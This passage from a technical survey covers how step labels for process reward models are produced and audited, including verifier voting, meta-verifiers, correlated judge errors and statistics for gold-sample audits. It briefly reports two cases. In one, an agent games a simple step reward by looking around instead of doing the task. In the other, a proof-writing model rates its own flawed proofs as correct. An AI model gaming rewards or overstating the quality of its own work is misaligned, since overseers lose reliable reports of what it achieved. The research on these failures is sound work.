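| Vote on the whole solution, then critique-and-merge | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Sixteen checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Right answer shown to the verifier | 66.4 | 63.2 |

In both versions and on all four parts of the benchmark, the step vote beat labels from a verifier that was given the right answer. *ScalePRM* attributes this to anchoring. The verifier with the answer tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that did not, which are the same errors that outcome supervision produces.

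But the verdict-only PRM did score higher when its labels were made with the known answer (66.4) than when they came from one check without it (63.9). *ScalePRM* describes no voting for the labels made with known answers, so it seems to compare sixteen checks without the answer to one check with it. Sixteen checks with the answer might have done better. The result is good evidence that extra checking can make up for a missing answer, but weaker evidence that developers should hide an answer they have.

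The larger verifier could also explain the quality of the labels. To test this, the developers repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the verifier. This model had also written the solutions and was the base model for the PRM. The PRM reached an F1 of 61.8 when trained on one check per solution and 65.1 when trained on the step vote. Zheng and colleagues had measured 52.2 when they prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself to criticise solutions. Training the model on its own single verdicts therefore seems to have raised F1 more than voting did, although the prompts differed. This may be because a model trained on tens of thousands of noisy verdicts learns something close to their average, which is already a kind of vote.

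### Reading a verdict from token probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues' method, uPRM (May 2026), scores candidate labellings of a solution's steps using a language model's token probabilities, without having the model write anything. It inserts a plus sign after each step that a candidate labelling treats as correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then reads off the model's probability for each sign at that point. A candidate's score is the first-error log-probability from the training objective, with these probabilities in place of a trained PRM's. Suppose the plus sign has probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 after the three steps of a solution.

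| Candidate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First error in step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error in step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| First error in step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.07 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.29 |

A developer could stop here and label step 2 as the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues use this method, in which the model judges one solution at a time, as their baseline.

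Their own method joins about 13 solutions, each with its candidate signs, into one text and scores them together. The model therefore reads the earlier solutions and their signs before the later ones. Language models can learn a task from examples in a text, so if the earlier signs are right, the right signs on later solutions should become more probable, and a good set of labels should get a high total score.

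The method then trains a PRM, built on the same language model, to find such sets. The PRM proposes a first error for every solution, and reinforcement learning rewards proposals with a high joint score. The training solutions come from PRM800K, without their human labels. After training, the PRM scores each solution on its own, so only training requires the long joint text.

Joint scoring could also give a very high score when every solution had the same label, either "the first step is wrong" or "there is no error", regardless of what the solutions contained. This happens because another plus sign is easy to predict after a dozen solutions with nothing but plus signs. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about 75% of the labels in a batch fall into these two patterns. The penalty prevents these two patterns, but a less obvious one could still earn a high score.

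The training objective has a further safeguard, an entropy term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ S(j_1, \dots, j_N) \right] + \frac{\gamma}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

S is the joint score, $p_n$ is the PRM's distribution over possible first errors in solution n, and H is the entropy of that distribution, which is high when the PRM spreads probability over several positions. The constant γ sets how much the entropy counts. Gadetsky and colleagues set γ to 3. At 1, the PRM's predictions became almost certain within 400 training steps, and at 9 they stayed nearly uniform, so the PRM learned little.

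The joint score was highest at γ = 1, but the method's designers rejected that setting because the PRM might have been fitting quirks of the score. So they trust plausibility only up to a point, which they found by watching for collapse in the training curves.

The next table compares uPRM with its baseline on ProcessBench. The last column gives Zheng and colleagues' results for the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a majority vote over eight written critiques of each solution.

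| Part of ProcessBench | Judge reading plus and minus signs | uPRM | Written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.2 |

uPRM is far better than the judge it learned from, especially on the hardest problems. That judge is a weak baseline, though, because it has to give its verdict without any reasoning. Letting the untrained model reason in words gave better results on every part, at a much higher cost per solution. On Omni-MATH, uPRM located 34% of the errors and accepted only 48% of the error-free solutions. These are poor labels for anyone who needs to know which step is wrong, even though uPRM roughly matched PRMs trained on labelled steps at choosing among eight answers.

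### Checking whether a reported fault is real

Majority voting works badly for faults that a verifier rarely notices. If the verifier spots a subtle gap in one check out of ten, a majority of sixteen checks will almost never reject the step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., November 2025) gives a confirmed fault more weight than any number of clean reports. The system writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. It labels whole proofs, not steps, but its verifier has to name the faults behind its score.

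To get the first labels, the team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write the proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

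This reward gives a verifier full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the verifier invents the fault. To fix this, experts also rated the verifier's analyses, and the team used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct score based on an invented fault would earn nothing if the meta-verifier gave the analysis a rating of 0.

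The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Both ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from it, so human ratings might have shown a smaller improvement.

As the proofs became harder, labelling them by hand took longer. The team replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses the proof n times.
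2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis stands if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

A verifier that detects a subtle gap in 10% of its analyses has a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 independent analyses. Repetition also multiplies false alarms. A verifier that reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its analyses of a sound proof has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64. The procedure therefore relies on the meta-verifier to remove false alarms, and it assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. If the verifier never detects a proof's fault, the proof gets a 1 however many analyses are run.

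In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgments, but they give no figure. Experts had supplied the original scores and the ratings of the analyses, and they graded the final competition proofs. They judged that the system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. When the system had not fully solved a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. Of all these methods, this one has the best evidence that a model's approval means an argument is valid, but the evidence comes from only 24 competition problems.

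Shao and colleagues also found that a model judges work it has just written too leniently. When they asked the proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They had to explicitly reward honest self-assessment to change this.

### Asking a decision model about each step

A developer can also query an existing model during training instead of using a PRM. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, by Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), does this with a decision model, a pretrained model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each (*The Blindfolded Controller*, 2026). In their method, DM-PRM, the decision model receives a log of everything an agent did and answers yes or no to whether each step made progress toward completing the task. Its answers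 are probabilities, so there is no text to interpret.

The score $p$ of a step becomes a credit by comparison with the other steps that the agent took in its attempts at the same task:

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, \, 0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Training adds the credit, times a weight, to the step's ordinary advantage. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.20, a step that scores 0.45 gets a credit of +1.5 and one that scores 0.05 gets −0.5. The credit exists even when every attempt fails and GRPO alone has nothing to learn from.

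Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

| Test | GRPO alone | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

These are large gains, and the judgments behind them look sensible. On household episodes that mixed expert and random actions, picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and picking up any other object scored 0.07. A simple rule that rewarded every valid action with a new effect did much worse, and the agent learned to satisfy it by looking around. After 60 rounds of training, in one run each, the policy solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms with the rule, 37.1% without any step credit, and 72.1% with the decision model.

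Sensible scores can still train the agent to behave badly. On the shopping site, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so the decision model gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and searches 0.46. With the formula above, the agent learned to search more and buy less. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 over three rounds of training. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

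DM-PRM needs no step labels for training, but it uses other ground-truth information. The decision model's log ends with a line recording whether the agent completed the task, so somebody must be able to check the outcome. The questions also specify which kinds of action count as progress. For the shopping site, Fan and colleagues chose the wording by trying four versions on scripted steps whose correct labels they knew. The decision model, Jev, is a closed commercial product, and Fan and colleagues don't know what data its makers trained it on.

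The decision model's scores measure progress rather than validity, and nobody has shown that they carry over to written reasoning. Fan and colleagues ran the model on samples from ProcessBench and three other error-detection tests, but only to compare its cost with that of a large language model as judge, and they report no accuracy for either. The decision model cost between 6 and 73 cents per thousand items, while the judge cost between $10.70 and $27.20.

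### When the mistakes are shared

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but it does little about mistakes that come from a misconception, because the model repeats them. For a verifier that misses 30% of false steps on average, the table shows how often a majority of sixteen checks (nine or more) would accept a false step under different assumptions about how the misses are distributed across false steps.

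| Where the misses fall | One check misses | The majority misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every false step has a 30% chance of passing each check, independently | 30% | 2.6% |
| A quarter of false steps pass 90% of checks, and the rest pass 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 30% of false steps pass every check, and the rest pass none | 30% | 30% |

In the middle case, the verifier accepts the deceptive steps in more than 14 of 16 checks on average. A developer who treated strong agreement as a sign of quality would trust these labels the most. The gain from voting in *ScalePRM* suggests that some of its verifier's mistakes vary between checks, but it cannot show how many stay the same.

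Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is not far from judging a step. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts the number of judges k and their average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

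$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\varphi}$$

This gives 2.18 independent votes for the nine judges. Sixteen judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.3, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Correlations can be much higher. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by three language models, the correlation was 0.96 and the three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

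With two judges, the rate of shared mistakes has an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the chance that both accept a false claim. If the judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1 (1 - p_1) \, p_2 (1 - p_2)}$$

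Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% will wrongly agree 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the weaker judge also makes all of the better judge's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will wrongly agree about 2.5% of the time. In experiments with 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

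Gorbett and colleagues also tested pairs of models from different families, using simple classifiers that extract a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

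*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a more favourable result for selecting final answers, using twelve answers by one model to each of 30 competition problems. A majority vote among the twelve was right on 36.7% of the problems, and a panel of models from different developers was right on 56.7%. One model tends to repeat its mistake, whereas different models usually make different ones, so their wrong votes are spread across different answers and the right answer gets the most votes. This advantage does not fully carry over to step labels. A wrong answer to a competition problem can be almost any number, but a step verdict has only two possible values, so any two judges who get it wrong agree.

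Developers can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one mistake, so the rate at which this happens is a lower limit on false agreement. Developers could test steps the same way by asking separately about 100 = 3 × 33 + 1 and 100 = 3 × 33 + 2. The test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the experiments, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts.

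### From mathematics to tasks without answers

*ScalePRM* and uPRM make labels without known answers, but all the evidence that they work comes from mathematics, where answers exist. *ScalePRM* uses mathematics because its correctness can be checked objectively, and suggests that moving to other subjects would take only more computation. A small comparison with the developers' own step judgments also favoured the vote, but it covered mathematics too.

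There is reason to expect worse results elsewhere. Liu measured how often every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, 4.0% of those in OlympiadBench, 3.0% of the science questions in GPQA, and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Shared errors on these tests can be caught with an answer key. If most models share a mistaken view of what makes a good experiment, their votes on a research plan will agree, and there is no key to expose the mistake.

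Of these methods, *DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closest to the case where no exact verifier exists, because a proof has no final answer to check against a reference. Experts had to score the first proofs and rate the first analyses of proofs before models could produce the labels without people, and experts were needed again to confirm that the finished proofs were valid.

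## Auditing the labels

Developers cannot tell from a training run how many of its step labels are wrong. People, rollouts and language models all mislabel steps, and in one comparison described earlier, rollout labels were wrong for more than half of the solutions. An audit, ideally done before training, measures the error rate by comparing the labels with a gold sample labeled by experts. Another model is a poor substitute for the experts, since models make many of the same mistakes.

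### Drawing the gold sample

An audit can follow this procedure:

1. Sort the labelled solutions into groups by difficulty and by source, meaning the policy that wrote the solution and the method that labelled it.
2. Draw whole solutions at random from each group, and record what share of the group they make up.
3. Give each solution to two experts, who see neither the existing labels nor each other's.
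4. Calculate how often the experts agree before they talk to each other.
5. Let them exchange reasons, and call in a third expert if they still disagree. Mark whatever remains in dispute as unresolved.
6. Compare the existing labels with the settled ones. For each group, report the share of wrong steps labelled correct (false acceptance) separately from the share of correct steps labelled wrong (false rejection).

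Grouping solutions by difficulty matters because labels tend to be worst on hard problems, which may be rare. If a tenth of the solutions are to Olympiad problems, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten of them. The auditor can instead draw 50 from each group, but must weight each group's error rate by its share of the full set. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong on ordinary problems and 30% on Olympiad problems. The evenly split sample would show about 17.5% wrong, while the true figure for the full set is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%.

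Experts should check steps without seeing the existing labels, which can sway them. *ScalePRM* attributed the errors of a verifier that had seen the right answer to this kind of anchoring, and an expert who sees "correct" beside a plausible step may be just as easily swayed. It is harder to decide whether to show experts a worked solution. Zheng and colleagues provided one, but it could make an expert suspicious of a valid, unfamiliar approach. Open problems have no worked solution to show, so auditors should expect slower work and more disagreement.

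### What 89% agreement can hide

In a small audit of this kind, *ScalePRM*'s developers labelled 75 solutions, containing 788 steps, without seeing the method's labels. The majority vote of sixteen checks matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

If the 788 steps were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 89% would be

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{788}} \approx 0.022$$

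or about 2.2 percentage points. But a verifier that misreads a problem will probably misjudge several steps of the same solution. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of steps per solution and r is the correlation between errors within a solution. *ScalePRM* does not report r. If it were 0.1, which is only an assumption, the variance would nearly double at 10.5 steps per solution, and the margin would be about 3.1 points. The 788 steps would then be worth about 400 independent ones. The vote's lead of 13 points over the single check is well outside the margin either way.

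An accuracy of 89% per step also means that a much smaller share of whole solutions have every label right. If errors are independent, all the labels are right in only 31% of ten-step solutions (0.89¹⁰), or 6% with the single check. If errors cluster, more solutions have no wrong labels. With the same assumed correlation of 0.1, a standard model of clustering (the beta-binomial) gives 45% for the vote.

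Raw agreement also flatters a labeller when most steps are correct. Suppose that three quarters of the 788 steps were, which is close to the share in PRM800K. A program that marked every step correct without reading it would then agree with the developers 75% of the time, just one point less than the single check. Chance-corrected agreement removes this advantage. For two labellers, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

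$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same totals of "correct" and "wrong" verdicts but assigned them to steps at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The program that accepts everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.75$, so its kappa is 0. If the majority vote also marks three quarters of the steps correct, $p_e$ is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and 89% agreement gives a kappa of 0.71.

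Kappa does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, and *ScalePRM* does not report them separately. The vote disagreed with the developers on about 87 steps. If three quarters of the steps were correct, the sample had 591 correct steps and 197 wrong ones. The table shows three ways the 87 disagreements could be divided between the two kinds of mistake.

| Where the 87 disagreements fall | Wrong steps labelled correct | Correct steps labelled wrong | Kappa |
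|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong steps | 44% | 0% | 0.66 |
| In proportion to the number of steps | 11% | 11% | 0.73 |
| All on correct steps | 0% | 15% | 0.74 |

The labels in the top and bottom rows have the same raw agreement and similar kappas, but they would affect a policy differently. A PRM trained on the top row would learn to accept nearly half of all mistakes, while one trained on the bottom row would learn to be too strict.

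Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If both labellers mark 90% of the steps correct, 89% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.39. No single kappa value can therefore serve as a pass mark, and an audit report should include the four counts (correct and wrong steps, each labelled correct or wrong) so that readers can calculate the measures they need. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that allows for more than two labellers and for missing labels.

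Estimating the false acceptance rate takes a larger sample than estimating overall agreement because only the wrong steps count towards it. With 197 wrong steps, a rate of 11% has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points before allowing for clustering. An auditor who cares most about false acceptance should draw extra solutions from groups where errors are common.

### When experts cannot agree

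When annotators continue to disagree about a solution, the usual response is to discard it, as Zheng and colleagues did with 30% of theirs. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs a definite answer for every item. In an audit, however, discarding these solutions makes the labels look more accurate than they are, because the disputed steps are probably the ones that a cheap labeller also finds hardest.

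Asking experts for their reasons can resolve some of these cases. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution, named its type and explained it. If they disagreed, each read the others' explanations and either changed their label or wrote a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided again. The team discarded only about 15% of the solutions. This share is lower than in ProcessBench partly because two matching labels out of three were enough, whereas Zheng and colleagues required three. Some annotators may also have given way to a more confident colleague, so an audit should calculate agreement from the labels that experts gave before any discussion.

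When two labelers disagree, both answers are sometimes defensible. A step that skips part of an argument may be fine for a specialist but inadequate for a student, and the instructions may not specify the reader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: people may interpret the task differently, make careless errors, or consider several answers reasonable but have to pick one.

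Forcing experts and a model to choose one label can make them appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose 40% of experts consider a step valid, 20% consider it invalid and 40% think either label is reasonable. If the undecided experts choose "invalid" four times out of five, 48% of the experts' labels will be "valid" and 52% "invalid". A model with the same distribution of opinions that chooses "valid" whenever it is undecided would say "valid" 80% of the time. The audit would record a large difference in judgment, although the experts and the model differ only in how they break ties.

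Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity. The model that ranked best under a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. Toxicity is more subjective than algebra, so the effect on step labels in mathematics is probably smaller, but judgments about a research plan may be just as ambiguous. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

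Auditors can then report each error rate twice, counting the unresolved steps first as correct and then as wrong. Suppose a gold sample has 750 correct steps, 200 wrong ones and 50 unresolved, and the existing labels accept 30 of the wrong steps and 40 of the unresolved ones. The false acceptance rate is 30 out of 200 (15%) if the unresolved steps count as correct, and 70 out of 250 (28%) if they count as wrong. With a range this wide, the labelling instructions probably need revising before anyone trains on the labels. During training, developers can leave out unresolved steps or give them fractional labels.

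### Stretching a few gold labels

Expert labels are expensive, so auditors would like to use cheap verdicts to reduce the number they need. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a method for doing this without assuming that the cheap verdicts are right.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a large label set is right. A second model judges all the steps, and experts judge a random sample of n others from the same source. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the experts find label j right and 0 if they find it wrong. Let $\tilde{s}_j$ be 1 if the second model agrees with the label and 0 if it does not. With N steps that only the model has judged, the estimate is

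$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( s_j - \tilde{s}_j \right)$$

The first term is the share of all labels that the model agrees with. The second is the share of gold-sample labels that the experts agree with, minus the share that the model agrees with. If the model agrees with 92% of 100,000 labels, and on 500 gold steps it agrees with 93% while the experts agree with 88%, the estimated label accuracy is 92 + (88 − 93) = 87%. A lenient model raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so its bias cancels. Running the calculation separately on steps labelled correct and steps labelled wrong gives the figures needed for both error rates.

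If the second model is unreliable, this estimate can be less precise than one from the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's verdicts in both terms by an automatically chosen weight λ. Setting λ = 1 leaves the formula unchanged, while λ = 0 uses only the experts' verdicts. When λ is well chosen, the result is at least as precise as the experts' average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased.

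*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between groups. Auditors can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to decide how many gold labels to buy. These formulas reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the model's verdicts carry no information.

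### Why a second model saves at most half

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves an upper bound on how much these methods can save. The paper studies a judge evaluating a model, but its result also applies to an audit, with the label set replacing the model. A step label has only two possible values, so a judge that is right about a step is also right about whether its label is correct.

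Let b be the share of labels that are right, and A the share of steps on which the second model is right. Let ρ be the correlation between the experts' scores s and the model's scores $\tilde{s}$. Their first result is that no unbiased method can stretch the gold labels by a factor of more than

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

however many cheap verdicts it uses. Their main theorem then states that

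$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b, \quad \text{then } \rho^2 \le 0.5 \text{ and therefore } \tau_{\max} \le 2$$

A second model that is no more accurate than the labels it checks can replace at most half of the expert work. Experts need to check about 940 independent steps to measure an accuracy of 89% to within two points, and they would still need to check about 470 with the best possible help from such a model.

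This is because a model of this kind makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong labels to find. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a second model is right on 90% of the steps, it also makes 100 mistakes. The savings depend on which steps the model gets wrong.

| The second model's 100 mistakes | Labels it disputes | Disputed labels that are wrong | ρ² | Gold labels stretch by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
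| It disputes 100 right labels | 200 | 100 | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| It disputes 50 right labels and misses 50 wrong ones | 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| It misses all 100 wrong labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Even in the best case, half of the disputes are false alarms. As wrong labels become rarer, the best case approaches a factor of 2 but never exceeds it. The worst case is a model that approves everything, which is 90% accurate here but useless.

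The theorem assumes that the experts' scores are binary, that the auditor samples at random, and that the method is right on average and treats the second model as a black box. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to models that give calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but prove this only for the prediction-powered estimate. Sampling by group can do slightly better than the limit, but in their experiments it rarely saved more than half of the gold labels compared with ordinary sampling by group.

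The limit rises if the second model is clearly more accurate than the labels, reaching a factor of 4 if the model makes half as many mistakes as the labels contain. A strong model can therefore save experts a lot of time when they audit a weak model's labels. But developers usually want their best available model to produce the labels, which leaves no stronger model to check them.

In practice the savings were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts the factor stayed below 2, except when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities raised it slightly, to just above 2 for one other model that was less accurate than its judge.

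Dropping the gold sample altogether carries a greater risk. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. X agrees with the judge on 95 questions (80 that both get right and 15 that both get wrong), while Y agrees on only 90. The better model gets the lower score because the judge marks every extra right answer as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when the models are right wherever the judge is right. A developer who compares two labelling methods by their agreement with a weaker model could see the same reversal.

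### Too few wrong steps

An audit should also count how many steps are correct, because training on accurate labels can still make a PRM too lenient. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct.

If a PRM cannot distinguish valid from invalid steps of a particular kind, it minimizes cross-entropy loss by predicting the share of those steps labeled correct in the training data. At 73.1%, each such step scores about 0.73, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The PRM therefore accepts plausible steps that it cannot classify, including the subtle mistakes it is most needed to catch.

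Existing PRMs show this pattern. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of solutions with errors inserted by language models, found two PRMs that were over 95% accurate on correct steps but averaged only 17% on wrong ones. On the same benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 95.4% of the correct steps but caught 30.7% of the wrong ones. But GenPRM-7B, which writes out its judgments, caught 73.9% of the wrong steps and approved only 52.3% of the correct ones. In science and logic tests, Sun and colleagues found that PRMs tended to overlook errors, while prompted language models tended to report too many. Labels from a prompted model may therefore err towards false rejection, which is another reason to measure both rates.

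Agrawal and colleagues propose a remedy called PRISM, which trains the PRM to compare steps. Each training example has one beginning of a solution and two possible next steps, one good and one bad. If the PRM scores them $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. If the PRM gives a good step 0.85 and a very similar bad one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the bad step's score hard towards 0, which may also lower the scores of good steps that resemble it. The pairwise loss only widens the gap. Every example contains one step of each kind, so the classes are balanced automatically.

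PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs. To make more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a bad next step because it comes too early. For instance, the final root of a quadratic equation does not belong straight after the equation. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates well, moves on to closer ones, and leaves out any it ranks in the wrong order.

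The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, measured on *PRMBench*.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

False acceptance fell by 22 points, while false rejection rose by about 8 points. If a shortage of wrong steps were the main problem, further training on balanced pairs should have helped even with the ordinary loss, but the second row shows that it lowered false acceptance by only 2.3 points. The change of loss seems to have mattered more than the balance of the data.

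The gains also depend on the benchmark. On ProcessBench, the F1 score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 for GSM8K and fell on the other three parts. On OlympiadBench, PRISM located 58.5% of the errors, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of the error-free solutions, down from 85.5%. The extra training pairs may be partly responsible, because they train the PRM to mark a true statement as wrong if it appears too early, whereas ProcessBench has a looser standard for missing justifications.

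Agrawal and colleagues accept more false rejections because they consider them less harmful. They prove that if a scorer never rejects a right answer, choosing among very many answers succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of right answers and α the rate of false acceptance. If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer, the probability of success approaches 1 even when it rejects many right ones. But real scorers make both kinds of mistake. With a false rejection rate of β, the limit becomes

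$$\frac{p(1 - \beta)}{p(1 - \beta) + (1 - p)\alpha}$$

False rejections also lower the limit, unless false acceptance is zero. If half of the answers are right and α is 20%, raising β from 0 to 50% lowers the limit from 83% to 71%. PRISM's trade still improved accuracy in most of the paper's tests of answer selection and guided search, by up to 33% and 22% respectively. Training a small policy with PRISM gave mixed results. The policy's score on GSM8K rose from 31.2% to 42.5%, but its scores on two of the other five tests fell slightly.

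### The audit record

An error rate is useful to other developers only if they know how it was measured. The table lists what an audit record should contain and applies that list to the spot check in *ScalePRM*. The paper reports the check in one sentence, as supporting evidence and not as a full audit.

| What to record | *ScalePRM*'s spot check |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced the labels, including model versions and the number of checks | Qwen3-32B, with a majority vote over sixteen checks |
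| The instructions, including the definition of a correct step and the rule for steps after an error | The verifier's prompt is public; the developers' own labelling rules are not stated |
| How the auditor drew the sample, with groups and weights | 75 solutions and 788 steps; method of selection not stated |
| Who made the gold labels, what they could see, and how often they agreed before discussion | The developers, without seeing the synthetic labels; agreement among them not stated |
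| False acceptance and false rejection, with counts and intervals that allow for clustering | 89% overall agreement; no split and no interval |
| Unresolved steps and other known gaps | Mathematics only; unresolved steps not stated |
| The date of the audit and the version of the label set | Not stated |

Known gaps should include kinds of reasoning that the label set lacks, such as proofs by contradiction, which are missing from Kamoi and colleagues' logic data. The date matters because developers often add solutions from newer policies, and the old error rates may not apply to them.

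These methodological obligations follow from what a reader needs to trust the labels. No general law requires developers to audit step labels in this way. The closest official rule is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. It calls for data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. It also lists annotation and labelling among the practices developers must manage, but sets no maximum error rate. Article 10 would not normally apply to a PRM used only for research on mathematical reasoning, but it could apply to one that marks students' proofs, because the Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

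## Testing the trained model under distribution shift

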